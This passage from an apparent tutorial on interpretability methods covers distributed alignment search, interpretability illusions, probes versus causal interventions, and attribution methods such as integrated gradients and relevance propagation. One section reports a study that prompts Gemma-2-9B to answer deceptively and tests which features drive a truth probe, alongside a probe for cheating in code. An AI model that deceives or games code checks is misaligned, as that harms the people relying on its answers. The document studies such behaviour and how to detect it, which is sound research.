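In the rotated bird classifier, the background lies along (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between the first two units. The lakeside landbird has values of −0.21 and 1.91 in those units, which give a background value of 1.2. Replacing that value with the forest's −1.2 changes the units to −1.91 and 0.21 and leaves the wing value at −1.5. The margin is then −3.9, the same as when the background had its own unit.

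Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns the direction when nobody knows it. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the method, DAS learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the activations without changing any lengths or angles, and matches a hypothesised variable to k of the rotated coordinates. The steps are:

1. Write down a hypothesis about how the network solves the task, including the intermediate variable to look for.
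2. For many pairs of inputs, work out what the answer should be if the base kept everything except this variable, which takes its value from the source.
3. Rotate both representations with R, copy the k coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted answers more likely, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
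5. On new pairs, count how often the network gives the predicted answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

With k = 1, the swap in step 3 is the formula above, and v is one row of R.

In a simple example of step 2, the input is a left pair and a right pair of items, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One hypothesis is that the network first computes whether the left pair matches, then compares that result with the right pair. If both pairs match in the base and neither matches in the source, the answer to both inputs is "true". Swapping only the left pair's result into the base should change the answer to "false", because the network would then treat the left pair as not matching while the right pair still matches. A direction that carried only the source's final answer would fail this test, because swapping it would leave the answer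 as "true".

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used DAS to find a direction for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. Each prompt was a name followed by "was born in 19", and they calculated an expected decade from the probabilities of the next digit. Swapping along the right direction should move the expected decade from the base person's to the source person's. With no swap, the mean squared distance from the source person's decade was 13.7, a typical error of 3.7 decades. Swapping along the DAS direction reduced it to 6.4, a typical error of 2.5 decades, so the answer moved only part of the way towards the source person's decade. Swapping along the direction from an unpenalised linear probe left the distance at 13.7. The researchers fitted and tested the directions on the same 8,000 prompts, so the results for new people could be worse.

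DAS can also show where a variable first appears. In the names task, Wu and colleagues trained a one-dimensional DAS swap for the position of the repeated name at several points around layer 8 of GPT-2 small, counting from 0. Accuracy was about 11% on the vector entering the layer, 48% on the output of its attention block and 69% on the vector leaving the layer. The attention block therefore seems to supply most of the information. Swapping in any one of its heads gave 0% accuracy, and swapping in the two most important heads together gave less than 20%.

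### Swaps that open an unused pathway

A direction found by DAS can transfer an answer perfectly without being part of the route that normally produces it. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number. For an input x, the hidden representation and the output are

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with x but has no influence on the output. The second would influence the output, but it is always 0. The third carries x to the output. Now swap along (1, 1, 0), divided by √2 to give it length one, from an input x′ into an input x. The representation becomes

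h_patched = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, h changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The swap has transferred the answer perfectly, although h₃ still holds the old number. The difference between the inputs came from the first unit, and the swap wrote half of it into the second, which is never active in a normal run.

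Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They argue that it should be common in MLP blocks, whose hidden activations affect the rest of the network only through an output matrix. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the directions at right angles to them form its row space. DAS can combine a null-space direction along which activations differ between inputs with a row-space direction that is normally inactive.

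They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the names task. The table gives the average fall in the margin as a share of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name now scores higher than the right one.

| Swapped part | Fall in margin | Answers changed |
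|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the null-space part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's effect. Swapping the whole MLP did not reduce the margin, so the large effect of one direction inside it needs explaining.

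Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They count the 4.2% of answers that changed as a failure to find anything, given a task accuracy of about 92%. They also show that the row-space test can reject the correct direction. In the copying network, h₃'s direction is (0, 0, 1), and its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the way from 1 to 5.

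That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, the swap gives 5, the full effect. But the test still doesn't distinguish the two directions. This network has only one output, so the row-space parts of both directions lie along (0, 2, 1), and after rescaling both transfer the answer perfectly. Without rescaling, the misleading direction even does better, keeping 40% of its effect. The test is more informative in the MLP, whose row space has many dimensions, but we should not rely on it alone.

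Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues disagree more deeply about what belongs to a network's computation. The term 2h₂ equals (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), and in a normal run both bracketed terms equal x. So the network can be described as computing x − x + x, and the swap along (1, 1, 0) replaces only the first x. Wu and colleagues consider this a real fact about a distributed representation. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions, but in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. They also find it implausible that so many MLPs contain pairs of signals that exactly cancel. Their caution seems right when the goal is to explain an actual decision, because signals that always cancel contribute nothing to the answer in a normal run, even if an investigator can use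 them to control the output.

Whichever description one prefers, some checks make a swap more trustworthy:

- Swap the whole component as well. In the copying network, swapping h₁ and h₂ together leaves the output unchanged, which exposes the cancellation.
- Check whether the patched values occur in normal runs. In the example, h₂ became 2, although it is 0 for every input.
- Train DAS on many pairs and test it on pairs with no examples in common with the training set.
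- Include pairs for which the hypothesis predicts an answer different from the source's.

The last two checks respond to another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in a larger GPT-2 model. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair only has to produce the source's answer for that pair. Such a direction probably would not work for other facts, and it would not show how the model recalls facts.

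### Limits on the alignment map

DAS rotates the activations before swapping coordinates, but features might not lie along straight directions. A more general method uses an alignment map φ, which can be any reversible function of h. The investigator swaps some coordinates of φ(h) and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom can make the test meaningless. For any algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map makes the network match it perfectly under swaps, provided that five conditions hold:

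- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same representation.
- At every layer, some representation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units and layers to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition makes the result less surprising. If every representation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm in place of the network. It can work like a lookup table, recovering the input and calculating whatever variable the algorithm needs. By the third condition, it can then produce a representation that leads to the required answer.

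The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues could often find one by training. On the task with two pairs of items, rotations matched the network well in early layers but much less well in the third. Nonlinear maps were close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent evidence about the variable's location disappeared. They also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On the names task, nonlinear maps matched randomly initialised language models perfectly, even though these models could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs held out of training, so testing on new pairs does not solve this problem.

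No map worked for an algorithm that stores the first item and calculates the answer from it; accuracy stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map, since the first item did seem to be present in the hidden layers.

For a match to be meaningful, the investigator has to restrict the map before the experiment. Rotations are the usual choice. On the names task, they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the quality of the match roughly tracked how well the model did the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead restricts the map to linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. A randomly initialised network is a useful baseline here, as it is for probes. If the investigator uses one map to locate several variables, each variable also needs its own block of coordinates.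 *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show that each variable has its own block.

Any restriction is also an assumption about how networks store information. Rotations can miss a variable with a nonlinear representation, and researchers have reported such representations in small recurrent networks. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no known study had shown a nonlinear representation playing the causal role of a variable in a pretrained large language model. That made linear maps a reasonable starting point, but failing to find a variable with them does not prove that it is missing.

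*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose that a language model chooses between "is" and "are" using a direction whose value is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Add a unit whose value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman" and which has no connection to later layers. Take "The woman next to the counter" as the source and "The man next to the counter" as the base, and swap along the diagonal between the unit and the number direction. The gender values differ by 4, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of the base's two coordinates. The number value rises from −1 to 1, so the model continues with "are", which makes it look as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

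In the copying network, the swap relied on a unit that was always 0. The number direction here is active in ordinary sentences, and its new value of 1 is normal for a plural subject, so checking for unusual values along it would not reveal the problem. The researchers also found such false matches in trained models, on word agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the hypothesis under swaps is necessary for a feature to be a faithful explanation, but not sufficient.

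In the gender example, the ordinary answers already contradict the false rule, because the model writes "is" after both sentences. If a false rule agreed with the ordinary answers, the investigator would have to test whether the property normally changes the value along the direction that controls the output. Gender doesn't change it here, since the number value is −1 for both "man" and "woman", and swapping the gender unit alone has no effect.

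## Comparing what can be read with what is used

A network can ignore information that a probe reads easily and use information that a probe reads poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang describe finding both in a single image classifier.

### A network that counts shapes

Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, to count shapes in artificial images. Each image contained one to ten black shapes. A square filled one of the patches that the transformer treats as tokens, and a rectangle filled three. After fine-tuning, the network counted the shapes correctly in every training and test image.

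They then built pairs of images. In the simplest pair, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. They copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "1". They tested three replacements, each in both directions:

- They exchanged the rectangle's tokens for the empty patches at the same place in the other image. This changed the count only in early layers.
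- They exchanged the square's token for its counterpart. Both images contain the square, so one might expect no effect. But in the middle layers, the network gave the count of the image that the token came from.
- They exchanged the CLS token. This changed the count only in the final layers.

They also trained linear probes to predict the count from one token at a time.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
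|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens: probe accuracy | Low | Weak but rising | Over 90% |
| Object tokens: effect of a swap | Changes the count | Changes the count | None |
| CLS token: probe accuracy | Low | Rises above 90% | Over 90% |
| CLS token: effect of a swap | None | None | Changes the count |

Huang and Chang suggest that the attention blocks explain this pattern. In the middle layers, these blocks may still be adding information from the object tokens to the CLS token. Swapping an object token would then affect the answer, while later additions would override a swapped CLS token. By the final layers, the blocks have stopped adding this information, so the object tokens hold an accurate count that no later step uses. Huang and Chang call this explanation preliminary.

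As in Wang and Lu's experiment, the architecture guarantees that swapping object tokens has no effect after the last attention block, but swaps can stop having an effect earlier. In a test with up to four objects, swapping in the rectangle's tokens had no effect from layer 9 onwards (counting from 0), although two more layers still had to run.

Although probe accuracy was low in the middle layers, the count in these tokens is better described as hard to read than as missing. The probe had to identify one of ten counts, whereas the swap only had to change the answer from 1 to 2 or back. A rough indication of "more than one" in a token could be enough for the swap but not for the probe. The test with four objects is consistent with this explanation. When the receiving image contained only the rectangle, swapping in the rectangle's tokens from the four-object image raised the count to 2, and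 adding the tokens of two squares never raised it to 4. The probes also had only 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one network.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Probes and interventions can also give conflicting results about directions within a single representation. Emneby and colleagues explain how this happens with regression probes trained without a penalty.

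Their derivation describes the activations by their principal components, which are directions at right angles along which the activations are uncorrelated. The probe's squared error then splits into separate terms, one per direction, so we can work out each weight on its own. Let z be an input's value along one direction and f its target, both with their averages subtracted. Over n examples, the probe chooses the weight w that minimises

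Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz² + λ) = Σzf. Dividing by n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

In a sample of n examples, even a direction unrelated to the target will have some covariance with it. This covariance is typically about σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v is the standard deviation along the direction and σ_f is that of the target. Without a penalty, the direction's weight is then about σ_f/(σ_v √n), so an unrelated direction gets more weight the less it varies.

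Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One direction is noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The other carries the feature, with a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 11 | 0.000009 |
| Feature | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

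With only these two directions, the unpenalised probe points about 89 degrees away from the feature. Swapping the value along the probe's direction would transfer only about 0.05% of the difference in the feature between two inputs. The probe's predictions would still look normal because its large weight multiplies tiny noise values. The noise typically changes a prediction by 0.01, while the feature changes it by 0.5.

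Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first is a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on the probability of each state given the symbols so far, so the researchers could calculate the correct output after any change to these probabilities. They trained the probes to predict these probabilities. The second network is Llama-2-7B, with the birth-year task described earlier. In both, they compared unpenalised probes and ridge probes with DAS, which learns its directions from the results of swaps. The errors are mean squared errors, in different units for each network.

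| Network | Method | Probe error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
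| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unpenalised probes predicted the target most accurately but gave the least control over the output. For Llama, the error after intervening with them was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. The ridge probes predicted less accurately, but their directions and effects on the output were close to those of DAS, although their weights were fitted only to predict the target.

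Testing on new data sometimes reveals the problem. When the researchers held out a fifth of the Llama examples, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. On the small transformer, however, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe but still had almost no effect on the output. Sampling noise can't explain the main result on that network, because for that result the researchers fitted the probes to every sequence of up to eight symbols. The formula inflates any small covariance along a quiet direction, whatever its source, and Emneby and colleagues don't identify the source in this case.

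Directions that have no effect individually might still matter in combination. DAS searched all combinations of the 100 principal components with the largest weights in Llama's unpenalised probe, but found no direction that shifted the answer. A ridge probe does not simply favour whatever varies most. Llama's top principal component had a variance of 25,570, yet the best ridge direction gave it little weight.

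The derivation explains why unpenalised probes fail, but it does not guarantee that ridge probes succeed. The researchers chose each penalty by running interventions and picking the value with the lowest error. Too large a penalty made the results worse again. An investigator who picks the penalty by prediction accuracy may find a different direction. Logistic probes, which are more common for classification, need their own analysis.

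### Weights and patterns

More data would remove accidental covariance, but a probe's weights could still point away from the feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), using recordings of brain activity. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

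In their simplest example, two channels record a signal s and a distractor d, such as the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best way to recover the signal s is to subtract the second channel from the first, with weights of (1, −1). The weights are equally large, but the second channel contains none of the signal, and its weight only cancels the distractor. Haufe and colleagues call such weights an extraction filter. The activation pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the channels, is (1, 0).

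For a single score ŝ = w · x, one can calculate the pattern from the filter:

a = Cov(x) w / Var(ŝ)

If s and d are independent, Cov(x) times (1, −1) is (Var(s), 0), and dividing by Var(s) gives the pattern (1, 0). A channel without the signal can even get the larger weight. In a second example, the average of the first channel is 1.5 for one class and −1.5 for the other, while the average of the second channel is 0 for both. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The pattern again contains only the first channel.

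The distinction matters when we edit a representation. Adding the filter (1, −1) to the two channels raises s by 2 but also lowers d by 1, while adding the pattern (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, the pattern of the best linear discriminant points along the difference between the class means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares these vectors for 150 probes on two language models. The patterns and the differences of means had a median cosine of 0.99, so they pointed in almost the same direction. The cosine between the probes' weights and their patterns was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, which correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

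Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this difference affects behaviour. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models and compared a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ the covariance within classes. A small λ gives a direction suited to telling the classes apart, and as λ grows, the direction turns towards Δμ, as a ridge probe's does. Sadeghi and Becker used each direction both as a probe and for steering, which adds the direction to the representation during a run. They adjusted the strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

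Probes worked best when λ was about one to three times the average variance within classes, and steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance. At the best settings, the probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the direction that probed best changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Across ten layers of each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases.

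The results for sentiment are less clear. The best probe direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. When the researchers matched the texts used for probing and steering, this advantage shrank in one model and disappeared in the other two.

A difference of means is thus a sensible first choice for an intervention, but it can mislead by including correlated features. In the bird data, it gave the background almost as much weight as the wings because the two usually matched. Weights that cancel a correlated feature can also mislead, so whichever direction we use, we still have to test what it does inside the network.

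### The features behind a truth probe

Researchers sometimes explain a probe by listing the SAE features closest to its direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether those features also drive the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true. A linear probe on layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

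Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking used |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the feature's. The other used the gradient of the margin between "True" and "False" with respect to the feature's activation, which measures how much a tiny change in the activation would shift that margin. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, which is well above the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small overlap.

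The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing sets of equal size that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features.

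In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so these changes did not make the model more honest.

The probe's direction still matters, since removing it entirely flipped 18.1% of the answers. Each feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its alignment w · dᵢ times its activation, but the ranking by alignment ignores activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 5 adds 0.5. Many modestly aligned features can therefore together contribute most of the reading. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their contribution, and only three of these were among the 16 most aligned.

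| Removed | Change in the probe's reading | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 100% | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 40% | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 5% | 12.1% |
| 16 most aligned features | 16% | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 6% | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Removing the 16 most aligned features leaves most of the probe's reading in place, so a small effect on the answers is unsurprising. The features high in both rankings are harder to explain, because removing them hardly changed the probe's reading but flipped twice as many answers. Each feature's direction is only partly aligned with the probe's, so much of their effect probably came through the parts of those directions that the probe does not measure. Tiwari and colleagues instead interpret the result as showing that these features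 carry two thirds of the probe direction's effect, but they compare only the numbers of flipped answers, and the flips could have different causes.

This kind of analysis also requires an SAE that preserves what the probe reads. When Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe for cheating in code written by another model, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score, and the other 74% lay in the reconstruction error. Removing SAE features hardly changed the probe's predictions on the original activations.

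### When features become readable and effective in training

Information might become readable before a network learns to use it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for this delay in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved during training. Xun tested six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000.

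By step 1,000, probes on hidden states already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The models' own answer scores took much longer to separate the correct cases. For the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the effect with that of random directions of equal length. Adding the probe's direction made no clear difference in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped in only one, the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. At the threshold Xun used, about two of the 48 combinations would stand out by chance.

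Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. They are clearly readable early, although without an untrained model for comparison, this may owe little to training. The evidence that they become causal later is much weaker, because steering along the weights of logistic probes hardly ever worked, even at the end. Those weights can be poor directions for steering even when the model uses the information. Xun reports that stronger steering did no better, but this would also be expected if the directions were wrong. Testing with differences of means or DAS would help distinguish an unused representation from a badly chosen direction. Xun repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo-2, another model family, and found the same order but weaker effects.

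Steering along probe weights can work in Pythia. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, models had to recall which task a prompt had assigned to which name. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers pushed its hidden state away from that answer and towards either the answer a probe had decoded or the correct answer, using a vector half as long as the state. The table shows how many errors this corrected in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

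| Training step | Towards the probe's answer | Towards the correct answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 of 324 | 9 of 324 | 5 of 324 |
| 8,000 | 56 of 298 | 239 of 298 | 12 of 298 |
| 143,000 | 174 of 271 | 241 of 271 | 21 of 271 |

At step 8,000, pushing towards the correct answer already repaired 80% of the errors, so the later layers could respond to this information well before training ended. Much of the later improvement in probe-guided repair may have come from better guesses by the probe. But the researchers used different layers at different steps and did not record the probe's guess for each repair, so they could not separate the causes of the improvement.

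The final weighted sum, which the model also has to learn, may cause some of the delay. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a hidden state from the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters at step 1,000, after the words "The keys to the cabinet". "Is" got a higher logit than "are" when they used the model's weights for this sum from that step, but "are" got the higher logit when they applied the weights from the end of training to the same state. Retraining the last layer of the bird classifiers worked in a similar way.

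He and colleagues found that Pythia's final weights reorganise between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. They then trained small models that differed only in how fast the final weights learned. When these weights learned faster, the gap between what probes could read and what the model answered closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, but this is direct evidence that slow learning in the final weights can delay a model's use of information that probes can already read.

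### Drawing a conclusion from both tests

A successful probe may have found a correlate of the property instead of the property itself. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Intervening along the probe's direction would then test the effect of the correlate instead of the property.

Whether unused information is a problem depends on the purpose. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. It is acceptable for the model to represent an applicant's gender as long as its decision does not depend on it. A probe's success in reading gender from such a model would not be evidence of discrimination, but the probe could still help someone monitor the model.

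The counting transformer provides an example of each combination of results. "Accurate" refers to a probe's performance on new inputs compared with suitable baselines.

| Probe | Intervention | Example | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Changes the answer as predicted | CLS token, final layers | The network uses this information here. Report how much of the expected change occurred, since other routes may contribute. |
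| Accurate | Changes nothing | Object tokens, final layers | The information can serve for monitoring, but there is no evidence that it explains the answer. Try another direction, other layers and a search for backups before calling it unused. |
| Inaccurate | Changes the answer as predicted | Object tokens, middle layers | Something here affects the answer, but the probe has not identified it. Try a simpler target, a nonlinear probe or more data, with input pairs that differ in only one property. |
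| Inaccurate | Changes nothing | CLS token, early layers | Neither test gives a reason to include this part in the explanation. Both can miss information, so this is weak evidence that the property is absent. |

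## Dividing one decision among hidden units

Intervening on each hidden unit separately takes one run of the network per unit, which is too slow for large networks. Attribution methods score all the units in a layer with one or a few passes through the network. They differ in how they handle the nonlinear steps between earlier layers and the output.

### Activation times gradient

The gradient ∂y/∂h_j is the rate at which an output y changes with the activation h_j of unit j. The output can be a logit or, better, a margin. One backward pass gives the gradient for every hidden unit. Multiplying it by the unit's distance from a baseline value h′_j gives the score

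score_j = (h_j − h′_j) · ∂y/∂h_j

With a baseline of 0, the score is the unit's activation times the gradient. The score estimates how much y would fall if the baseline value replaced the unit's activation. When the baseline values come from another input, researchers call the method attribution patching, because it estimates the result of activation patching.

If only a weighted sum follows the unit, the estimate is exact. Otherwise it assumes that the slope at the actual activation continues all the way to the baseline, which can be badly wrong. Consider a unit whose effect saturates:

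y = 1 − max(0, 1 − h), at h = 2

Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a hidden unit's activation h goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At h = 2 the gradient is 0, so activation times gradient gives the unit a score of 0, even though setting h to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The method can also overstate a unit's contribution. If the output is max(0, h − 1) and h = 1.1, the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1.

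### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve both problems by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual values. They applied this method, integrated gradients, to pixels and other inputs. For a hidden layer, it becomes

IG_j = (h_j − h′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂h_j dα, with the gradient taken at h′ + α(h − h′)

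For the saturated unit, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output. In the other example, the gradient is 1 only on the last 0.1 of the path, and the score is 0.1.

The scores in a layer add up to the output at the actual values minus the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds because the integral adds up every small change in y along the path and assigns each one to the units that moved. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the total. For the saturated unit, ten steps give a score of 0.8 if the software counts the gradient at the kink as 0.

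The path can also start from a baseline image and run through the pixels. As the black image gradually turns into the photograph, the hidden activations follow a curve of their own. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call the resulting score conductance:

conductance_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j)(dh_j/dα) dα

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer along this curve, which made conductance much easier to calculate.

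Both paths satisfy completeness but can divide the total differently. Suppose y = h₁h₂ and both units go from 0 to 1. On the straight path, each unit gets 0.5. On the path the units follow as the input x goes from 0 to 1, with h₁ = x and h₂ = x², the first gets ∫x² dx = 1/3 and the second gets ∫x · 2x dx = 2/3. The function and the endpoints are the same in both cases, so completeness alone doesn't determine how much credit to give each unit.

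### Choosing a baseline

The baseline can change the answer even more. For the saturated unit at h = 2, completeness means that the score must equal 1 minus the output at the baseline:

| Baseline value of h | Output at the baseline | Credit for h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four scores are correct, but they measure different things. With a baseline of 1, the score compares the output at h = 2 with the output at h = 1, and the two outputs are the same.

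In the toy bird classifier, the contributions also depend on the baseline. Relative to the dataset average, the lakeside landbird's wings contribute −1.5 to the margin and the water background contributes 2.4. Relative to the same bird in front of a forest, the wings contribute 0 and the background contributes 2 × (1.2 + 1.2) = 4.8.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. This is suitable for explaining why the network recognised an object at all, but a matched input is often a more informative baseline for explaining why it chose one class over another. For hidden units, a baseline of 0, like zero ablation, can miss a unit whose low activation helped to decide the answer.

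### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Suppose that unit i sends z_ij = a_i w_ij to unit j, where a_i is its activation and w_ij is a weight, and that everything unit j receives adds up to z_j. LRP divides the relevance R_j of unit j in the same proportions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

If a unit with a relevance of 4 received contributions of 3 and −1, it passes back relevances of 6 and −2. These still add up to 4, and LRP is meant to conserve this total at every layer. But if the contributions were 3 and −2.9, which nearly cancel, the unit passes back 120 and −116. Practical versions of LRP modify the rule to avoid such extreme values.

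Without these modifications, LRP in a ReLU network reduces to input times gradient, according to *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021). It therefore has the same problem with saturation. In the example with h = 2, max(0, 1 − h) is 0, so the constant 1 gets all the relevance and h gets none.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different credit to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function. This objection matters less for hidden units, because those networks can have entirely different hidden units.

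*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extends LRP to trace a hidden channel's share back to the image. Its method, CRP, blocks the relevance of every other channel in the layer during the backward pass. The remaining relevance shows which pixels acted through the chosen channel, and its sum is the channel's share of the output. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary relevance map mostly highlighted the head. CRP showed that the largest share came through a channel for dotted textures and located those textures on the bird's body.

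Relevance can distinguish channels whose activations look alike. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of an image classifier that all responded to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were roughly reversed.

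They also used relevance to choose which channels to ablate. In a photograph of a safe, the relevance map highlighted a watermark. They set the 20 most relevant channels in that region to zero, one after another. The network's confidence changed, so the watermark did contribute, but they concluded that it was not decisive, which the relevance map alone could not show.

### From influence to contributions

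*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) ranked hidden units by the gradient of the network's output with respect to each unit, averaged over a chosen set of images, without multiplying by activation. The output could be the difference between two class scores. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential channel in one layer usually responded to the car's roof.

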